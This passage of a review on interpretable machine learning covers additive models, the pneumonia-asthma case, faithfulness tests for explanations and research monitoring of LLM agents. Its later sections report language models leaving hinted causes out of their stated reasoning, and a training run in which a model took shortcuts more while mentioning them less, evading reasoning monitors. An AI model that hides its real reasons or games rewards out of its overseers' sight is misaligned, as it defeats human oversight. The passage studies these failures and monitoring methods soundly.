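Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline and *f_j* is the curve for input *j*. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and about −2.2 for 10%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A program called the explainable boosting machine fits the curves by repeatedly cycling through the inputs. For each input, it fits a small tree to the remaining error, using that input alone. The age curve is the sum of all the small trees for age.

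*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presented a model of this kind for predicting deaths from pneumonia. The table uses the paper's approximate values for two patients with a very high fever, assuming that all the other curves contribute zero.

| | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
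| Total log-odds | −0.85 | −1.47 |
| Predicted risk of death | 30% | 19% |

Nobody needs a separate method to explain the 30%, because the column shows the whole calculation. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* objects that reading a value off a curve takes a computer, whereas anyone can add up points. It reserves the word "transparent" for models that people can calculate by hand. The difference might matter to a nurse at a bedside, but it would hardly matter to a bank.

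Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are harder to read. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) found a pair term that seemed to make people with high incomes and small loans more likely to default than people with low incomes and large ones, which they considered contrary to financial sense. However, a pair term is only a correction added to the two inputs' separate curves. Both curves ran in the expected direction, so the model's total may have been sensible, and even specialists can misread a readable model. Schwartz and colleagues also found that leaving out all the pair terms barely reduced accuracy.

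### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

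Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely than other patients to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have denied them that care.

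The neural networks had learnt from the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it but worried that they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so looked safer than they were. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. Correcting the asthma error in that model meant changing one coefficient.

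Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem with an additive model and the records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project had not recognised these two patterns. An expert could delete or redraw any of these terms. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, and a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reported that it performed as well as the best of the old neural networks.

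Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the asthma problem, however large the test. The test patients came from the same records as the training data, so those with asthma had also received intensive care and mostly survived. The model's low risk estimates for them therefore counted as correct, and deleting the asthma term would probably have lowered the accuracy score slightly. The danger would have appeared only once hospitals acted on the predictions.

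Reading the curves has limits too. Doctors noticed the asthma term because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and a wrong curve for a less familiar input might go unnoticed. Deleting a term may also leave much of its effect in place. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an additive model to identify people who had had a heart attack. It detected 89.0% of the men who had had one and 75.4% of the women. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs carried information about sex.

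Also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. But simply using different cutoffs for men and women did almost as well, and that works for opaque models too. The readable model made it easier to see where the gap came from, but it was not needed to narrow the gap.

### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect that accurate simple models are common. A dataset's Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Limited data is not enough to identify a single best model. On a test of 1,000 applicants, for example, a model that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from one that is right 79% of the time.

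If many widely differing models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably close to a simple function, which would then be about as accurate as the rest. Rudin presents this as likely, not as a theorem. The argument is most persuasive when outcomes are noisy, as in lending, where an application form can't show that the borrower will lose a job next year. It is less persuasive for recognising objects in clear photographs, where little noise obscures the differences between models.

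When many models are equally accurate, any single explanation is less certain. Suppose two credit models are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on income and the other on debt. If the first refuses an applicant for low income, the second might refuse the same applicant for a different reason or approve the loan. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model even though the choice between the models was nearly arbitrary. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data may produce a completely different model, but she sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A lender could also choose the model whose reasons are easiest to defend.

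Equally good models disagree more in some cases than in others. In the loan data that Schwartz and colleagues used, three kinds of model ranked nearly the same inputs highest. In the heart attack study, the additive model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of opaque tree-based models, but at only 0.83 with those of two large pretrained networks of similar accuracy. Some of that difference may reflect scale, because the pretrained networks gave much lower probabilities overall.

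### Accuracy on clinical and credit data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, found no loss of accuracy, and won a prize. More recent comparisons mostly support this finding for additive models, but not for the simplest ones.

The heart attack study used survey answers from 442,067 Americans. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided beforehand that an AUC difference below 0.005 would not matter, and the additive model's AUC was within that margin of all nine alternatives. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate opaque model took 19 minutes. The choice of inputs affected AUC far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that usually follow a diagnosis of heart disease, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC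 by about 0.05.

For credit, Schwartz and colleagues trained models on loans from the American platform Lending Club and tested them on later loans. The additive model performed slightly better, but the models were not extensively tuned, so the difference may mean little. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found a large gap on Taiwanese credit data, but their interpretable model was a plain logistic regression. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared all three types on 13 public datasets.

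| Data | Source | Linear or logistic model | Additive model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack, US | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Loan default, US | Schwartz and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | Kanziga and colleagues | 0.719 | not tested | 0.775 |
| 13 public datasets | Selbæk and Hammer | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The figures are AUCs. The last column gives the best opaque model in the first two rows, a boosted-tree model in the third, and an average of four opaque models in the fourth.

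Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin. The additive model, which had no pair terms, lost 0.017. A predictor they rebuilt from SHAP explanations alone scored 0.895, so they argue that a user can keep the opaque model's accuracy and still learn nearly everything the additive model would have revealed. But by their own account, the opaque model's remaining advantage comes from interactions between inputs, which an additive explanation cannot convey. The explanation therefore leaves out the part of the model that an additive model could not replace, which is the reason for using an opaque one. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that accuracy figures do not settle questions such as whether people can audit or contest a decision.

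Wider surveys of methods have found similar results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best, so a hospital or bank has to try several. The methods designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train.

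Comparisons on fixed datasets may understate the advantages of interpretable models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and repeating the analysis.

One compromise is to add an opaque correction to a readable model. Kanziga and colleagues did this with logistic regression and matched the opaque model on the Taiwanese data. They also tried it on a survey from four East African countries, predicting who had a bank account as a stand-in for lending decisions. Rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to get a prediction that depended heavily on the opaque part, and people with primary schooling or less were 32 points more likely than those with more education.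 If lenders used such a model, people with the least schooling would more often get the decisions that are hardest to explain.

### Images and text

A curve for each input is useless for an image, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. The nearest equivalent is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first estimates whether the image contains concepts that people have named, such as a "blue-whitish veil" in a skin lesion, and a simple model then makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A dermatologist who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

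Bie, Luo and Chen (2024), in *MICA*, ran the same system with and without the bottleneck on three sets of skin images to measure how much the bottleneck reduced performance.

| Dataset | Accuracy with bottleneck | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| PH² | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| SkinCon | 74.3% | 75.6% |

The differences are small and, with only three runs per system, not much larger than the variation between runs. The loss in performance can be much larger when the concepts leave out information needed for the diagnosis. On Derm7pt, an earlier concept model had an AUC of 0.73, while a version that let information bypass the concepts reached 0.83.

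Information can also get past the concepts when the model has no built-in bypass, a problem known as leakage. The network usually expresses each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and the exact value can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose that lesions photographed next to a ruler are more often malignant, because doctors measure the ones that worry them. The network could give the veil a score of 0.83 when there is a ruler and 0.81 when there is not. A dermatologist would read both as "veil probably present", but the second stage could use the difference in its diagnosis. One check is to round every score to yes or no. If accuracy drops sharply, the diagnosis may have depended on this extra information, though rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a veil is there.

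Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network matches the bird's head and throat to stored examples, adds up the similarities and bases its answer on the totals. The early versions were about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues derived them from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two throats but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

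The same two-stage design can be used on text when the output is a single prediction. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, which predicted hospital readmissions from inputs that included summaries of doctors' notes. Its AUC was 0.7833, against 0.7835 for boosted trees. The model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers looked at the six terms that added most to a given patient's risk. An LLM that writes free text is harder to handle this way, because nobody can list in advance all the concepts its answers might need.

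## Computer tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Researchers can often test whether an explanation is faithful to the model without asking people to judge it. They run the model thousands of times on altered inputs and check whether it behaves as the explanation implies. This works for heat maps, the reasons given for a loan refusal, and an LLM's written explanation of its own answer, though each version of the test can mislead.

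### Four tests and their weaknesses

Deletion is the most direct test. If an explanation ranks certain inputs highest, removing them should change the output more than removing others would. For a case *x*, researchers calculate

$$\Delta_k = f(x) - f(x_{-k})$$

where *f(x)* is the model's output for the full case and *f(x₋ₖ)* is its output without the *k* highest-ranked inputs. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant an approval probability of 0.80. It falls to 0.35 when the software removes the three inputs that SHAP ranks highest, but only to 0.70 when it removes three at random. The ranking has evidently found inputs that matter.

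When software deletes part of an input to test an explanation, it usually fills the gap with something else, such as a black patch on an X-ray, and the model may react to the patch. Researchers can retrain the model on patched images to reduce this reaction, but then they are testing a different model. Deletion also fails when inputs duplicate each other. A model that reports pneumonia if it detects either of two shadows will give the same answer when one is deleted, which makes each shadow look irrelevant. The test can also favour an explanation method that resembles it. SHAP fills gaps from a reference dataset, so it has an advantage if the test fills them from the same dataset.

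In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed scrambling the model instead, by replacing a network's learnt weights with random numbers and drawing the heat map again. This erases what the network learnt, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what it learnt. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map. Maps made from plain gradients did change. Passing this test proves little, however, because a map calculated from the weights by a meaningless formula would also change.

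Researchers can also plant a shortcut. They train a model on images in which a mark in the corner, for example, indicates the diagnosis. They add and remove the mark to confirm that the model depends on it, then check whether the explanation reveals this. This is one of the few tests in which they know the right explanation in advance. But planted shortcuts are usually more distinct than natural ones, and a method that finds a mark in the corner may miss a difference in brightness.

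A stability test makes a change too small to matter, such as adding a few cents to a card payment or harmlessly rewording a question, and checks that the explanation stays much the same. Passing is weak evidence on its own that an explanation is faithful, because a program that gave income as the reason for every loan refusal would always pass. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, since it should change if the small change alters the model's behaviour.

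### Heat maps on chest X-rays

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Two radiologists outlined each of ten kinds of finding, and three others did the same as a human benchmark. All seven methods matched the first group's outlines significantly worse than the second group did. Grad-CAM, which colours coarse regions using the network's later layers, was generally the best method. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

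These results do not show that the heat maps were wrong about the models, although many people read them that way. If a network detects a collapsed lung by spotting the drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the drain and score badly against the outlines. The benchmark measures whether a map would help someone find the disease, so a low score may be due to the map, the model or both.

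Later work has made this possibility look realistic. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model that takes both images and text to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images. One of the concepts with the most influence on its answers corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

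Janizek and colleagues credit heat maps with exposing shortcuts confined to one part of an image, such as the hospital-specific markers at the edge of an X-ray that earlier researchers found networks using. Like LIME's patches, heat maps are much less useful for anything spread across the image, and they cannot show which property of a highlighted object mattered.

### Disagreement, credit models and malware

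Comparing explanations with each other is cheaper than collecting radiologists' outlines. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same predictions, using data on defendants and borrowers as well as text and photographs. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked and even whether an input had pushed the output up or down. Data scientists interviewed by the team had no principled way to choose between the methods.

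Two methods can disagree without either being unfaithful, because they may answer different questions, as SHAP and LIME did in the freight example. They may also agree because they make the same mistake, which can happen when both run the model on unrealistic altered cases. When methods disagree, the answer a person gets from only one of them depends on which question somebody chose to ask.

Lenders face this problem when they have to give reasons for refusing credit. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models. They checked whether the inputs each tool identified as reasons were connected to the refusal, and whether different tools identified the same reasons for the same applicant. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered. No tool was best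 at every task, so a lender cannot assume that a tool that worked on another bank's model will work on its own model.

In security, Alexander Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods in 2020 on four neural networks. Three of the networks detected malicious software, and the fourth looked for vulnerabilities in code. Their tests included deletion and stability tests. Methods that use a network's internal calculations, such as integrated gradients, generally did better than LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. A company that buys a detector without access to its internals could use only the weaker methods.

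Deletion is particularly awkward in security. An intrusion detector may use both the number of packets in a connection and the number of bytes. Setting the packet count to zero while leaving thousands of bytes produces a record of traffic that cannot exist, and the detector's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats real attacks. Removing a piece of code from malware may leave a program that no longer runs.

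### What LLMs write about their own answers

Researchers usually test an LLM's stated reasons for an answer by adding a hint to the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's step-by-step explanation mentions the hint.

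Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another placed a supposed answer key in data tags around the question. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option. For Young's main measure, another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, so about three in ten explanations left out the real cause. The omission rate ranged from 10.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3% for Seed-1.6-Flash and depended little on model size.

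These results vary considerably with how researchers define a mention. Young also used a more lenient procedure that counted certain keywords as a mention and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three LLMs.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
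| Data tags contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. An explanation that mentions the professor and then gives scientific reasons for the answer passes the keyword test, but the main judge may fail it because it leaves the impression that the science determined the answer. The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the lenient procedure, with 98.9%, and seventh under the main one, with 68.3%.

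The wording of the hints also affects the results. An earlier test by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. In another study that Young cites, the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of a model.

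Many people see only the final answer, not the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 such cases into finer categories.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
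| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler reading is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever that reasoning contains. The effect on a patient is the same either way, but if the simpler reading is right, a hospital could fix the omission by giving staff access to the full reasoning.

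Hint tests have two other weaknesses. First, Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched to the hinted option for unrelated reasons. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the explanation would not have concealed anything. Second, the tests only find causes that researchers have planted. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues addressed this second weakness by using ordinary prompts without hints. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), they still found models justifying answers after the fact, at rates that varied widely between models.

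### When training changes the explanation

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) affect a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

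Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The first run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

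The result matters for any hospital or bank that plans to train a model to give better explanations. If staff give low ratings to reasoning that mentions an embarrassing factor, such as a patient's insurance status, the model may keep using the factor but stop mentioning it.

### Medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It used a hint that simply stated that a certain option was correct.

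| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

Telling a model the answer outright is close to giving it an instruction, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that models trained to follow instructions may be expected to comply. Their failure to mention the hint is harder to excuse. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion could get it back with a clinical argument attached and no sign that the model had merely agreed. Claude was open about the hint but no less likely to follow it.

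Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three sample questions whose correct answer was always option B. This pattern had misled older models, but the newer ones wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

In the same study's deletion test, each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which suggests that most of the evidence the models cited made no difference to their answers.

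Exam questions often contain redundant clues, however. One describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large bubbles inside the white blood cells, which all point to the same rare syndrome. A student could use every clue and still get the answer if one were removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

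They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and treat this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT originally got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its correction rate is based on only eight questions. Across all the deletions, ChatGPT's average accuracy fell by 2 points and the other two models' accuracy also fell, as one would expect if the models used some of the deleted evidence.

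*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones, which it calls the correctness paradox. Duplicate clues might account for part of this, because the questions that models find easiest may be those where no single clue is essential. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge explanations by whether the answers are correct. It also undermines the common safeguard of asking several models and trusting the answer if they agree, since they can agree for different reasons.

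A better test would change a clue instead of deleting it. *A rubric landscape* describes MamaBench, a benchmark that uses pairs of cases in which one detail changes the correct diagnosis. If a model's explanation relies on that detail, the model's answer should change when the detail does. So far MamaBench covers one medical specialty. The review also points out that the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and that nobody has an equivalent for the long free-text reasoning that doctors would read.

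### Driving models

Some experimental driving systems use models that describe camera images in text and explain why a manoeuvre is appropriate. In 2025 Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested 12 of these models on questions about driving scenes, with clear images, degraded images or no images. The models often gave plausible answers even without the images, apparently by relying on general knowledge and the wording of the question. For example, a statement that the car should slow down because of traffic ahead is right so often that a model can produce it without using the images.

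This test deletes an entire input, which avoids the problem of duplicate clues because no visual evidence is left. It does not establish what determines the car's path. A system that writes a reason and also plans a path could produce the two more or less independently, and a passenger might still find the explanation reassuring. To test the link, researchers would have to edit the scene, for instance by removing a pedestrian mentioned in the explanation, and check whether the planned path changes along with the text.

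### Reading a model's internal features

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model while it works instead of relying on its written reasoning. Demand for this is growing at AI companies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their work without writing it out, their written reasoning will explain less of that work, even when it is accurate.

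Janizek and colleagues applied the internal approach to medical images. They started with 20,000 common English words and added medical terms. A separate program scored how strongly each skin photograph matched each word. For each word, they found the pattern in the model's internal numbers that best predicted the score, and calculated how much strengthening that pattern would raise or lower the probability of the answer "malignant". They used the words with the largest consistent effects to identify concepts that may have influenced the model's answers.

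Two of the concepts suspected of influencing one model were "tattoo" and a term for bruise-like spots. The photographs that best matched them instead showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. In a photograph taken after the marking, ink is a good clue to cancer because a doctor was already worried about the lesion, but it is useless for a patient whom nobody has examined yet.

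To confirm the suspicion, the researchers drew blue and purple marks on artificial images of plain skin. On dark skin, the marks raised the predicted probability of cancer whether or not the prompt included worked examples. On light skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples. Both results matched the predictions from the internal analysis.

An odd pattern of errors prompted the study. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin. Ink may be part of the reason, since the examples changed how much the model relied on it. The drawing experiment establishes that the model used the ink, but not that the ink caused the difference in accuracy. To establish that, the researchers would have had to remove ink from real photographs and measure the errors again.

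They had first checked the method with planted features. They trained 60 versions of a model on simple shapes in which one feature, such as colour, usually went with a negative answer, then analysed each version on images where the same feature went with a positive one. The method identified the feature's true effect in 92% of cases. A method based only on correlations between the images and the outputs did so in 18%, because it described the new images rather than the model. The researchers' method failed on features defined by position, such as left or right, which heat maps handle well. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so they could not apply it to the commercial systems whose behaviour had prompted the question.

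In finance, researchers at Barclays have built a monitor for LLM agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the monitor as a research setup. Agents can place trades as well as look up balance sheets, and people can find a mistake in a log only after the agent has made it. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, therefore read the model's internal state just before it acts. A program called a sparse autoencoder separates that state into many features, few of them active at once. One simple classifier uses the features to estimate whether the next step requires a tool, and another estimates whether the tool's action is of low, medium or high risk.

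The monitor correctly identified whether a step needed a tool 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% of the time on Gemma 3 27B. It was most useful for catching missed tool calls. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in about a third of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged roughly three-quarters of those failures. It also raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

The risk classifier was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS, only slightly better than the 88.8% a monitor would have scored by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low-risk. For a bank, its performance on high-risk calls matters more. It recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of the others as low-risk.

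The features are meant to show an auditor why the monitor raised an alarm. For Gemma, the strongest risk features concerned passwords and logging in, which makes sense because the researchers had counted authentication as high-risk. Others are less helpful, such as a leading risk feature for GPT-OSS labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges". An LLM generated these labels from examples, so the labels are also explanations that need testing.

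Tatsat and Shater tested whether the features mattered by setting the most important ones to zero. Removing ten features changed the monitor's verdict on GPT-OSS in four of ten cases. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed one verdict in ten. They note that this concerns the monitor and leaves open whether the same features cause the agent to act. To find out, researchers would have to change the features while the agent is working and see whether it acts differently. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an earlier Barclays paper on credit risk and other financial uses, discusses such interventions as a way to reduce bias and false statements.

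A classifier that used the model's raw internal numbers, without separating them into features, predicted both tool use and risk more accurately than the readable monitor on the main test data. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the readable monitor because it gives staff something to inspect when it raises an alarm. A bank that mainly wants to stop bad trades might reasonably choose the more accurate one.

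## Anticipating errors before a system is used

The Barclays monitor reads an agent's internal state just before the agent acts. A hospital or bank would usually prefer to know whether a system is likely to get a case wrong before giving it the case. It could then send that case to a person instead.

### What is predicted, by whom and from what

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats forecasting whether a system will succeed as a separate task. The forecast can draw on information that the system does not use, such as how other systems did on similar cases. It can cover any measurable outcome, such as correctness, safety or response time.

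For a single case, the paper defines unpredictability as

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\bigr]$$

Here *i* is the case, *s* the system and *u* the user. The forecaster *p̂* gives a probability for each possible outcome *V*, *v* is what actually happens, and *S* is a penalty for a bad forecast. *F_b* contains every forecaster that someone could build with a budget *b* of data and computing power. *Q* is the average penalty of the best forecaster in *F_b*.

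A common penalty for inaccurate forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing distinguishes the cases where it fails. The best forecast is 70% every time, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More computing power would not reduce that penalty. But a self-driving car's failures may look random to a passenger and follow a pattern for an engineer with a year of driving logs, so a system's predictability depends on who is forecasting.

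By this definition, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the paper recommends weighing predictability against performance. The definition also separates predictability from simplicity. A model that gives every patient the same diagnosis is easy to understand, and its output is easy to predict, but predicting its errors would require diagnosing the patients.

The forecaster can be a person, the system itself or a second model. People have not done well so far. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people barely beat random guessing when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. Forecasting is easier after the system has produced an output but before anyone acts on it, though this requires running the system, and the forecast sometimes comes too late.

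An organisation that can predict an unreliable system's errors well can still use it within a "validity envelope", the conditions in which it can expect good results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which versions of GPT-3, an early LLM, tidied up data. A second model rejected every request for which it predicted less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% across all requests to 69.2% among the accepted ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

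### Forecasting where an LLM will fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 LLMs, each with 12 simple forecasters that saw only the text of an exam question. Most forecasters did about as well as chance, and the best had an AUC of around 0.7. AUC here measures how well a forecaster ranks failures as riskier than successes. The researchers also measured how many questions a user could keep while holding errors below a chosen limit. With the best pairs of LLM and forecaster, a user could keep a good share of the questions at a limit of 20%. That share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%, the range most hospitals would require.

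Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did better by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 scoring guides, covering features such as logical reasoning, social science knowledge and how unusual the question is. An LLM used the guides to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, mostly from 0 to 5. A nineteenth number measured how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 LLMs, they trained a forecaster on these 19 numbers and compared it with two others that used the question's text.

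| Forecaster's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text, read by a retrained LLM | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The figures are average AUCs, weighted towards the more accurate LLMs. The last column is the hardest test because it covers new benchmarks, which are published collections of tasks. There the word-vector forecaster did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because it had learnt which topics were difficult in the old benchmarks. Forecasts also deteriorated more for models that reason step by step. For OpenAI's o1, the best method's AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, it fell from 0.882 to 0.826.

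The demand scores also offer a kind of explanation. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 2 and a question's demand for it is 4, the gap predicts failure and gives a reason for it. That reason summarises the model's record on similar questions without describing what happens inside the model.

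Microsoft's summary of this work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 preprint of the work, which *Nature* has since published, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, and the two models' AUCs on new tasks are 0.85 and 0.84. These figures can't be read as accuracy, because if an LLM is right 90% of the time, a forecaster that always predicts success is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

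Forecasters of coding agents have had similar results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a formula from exam design:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

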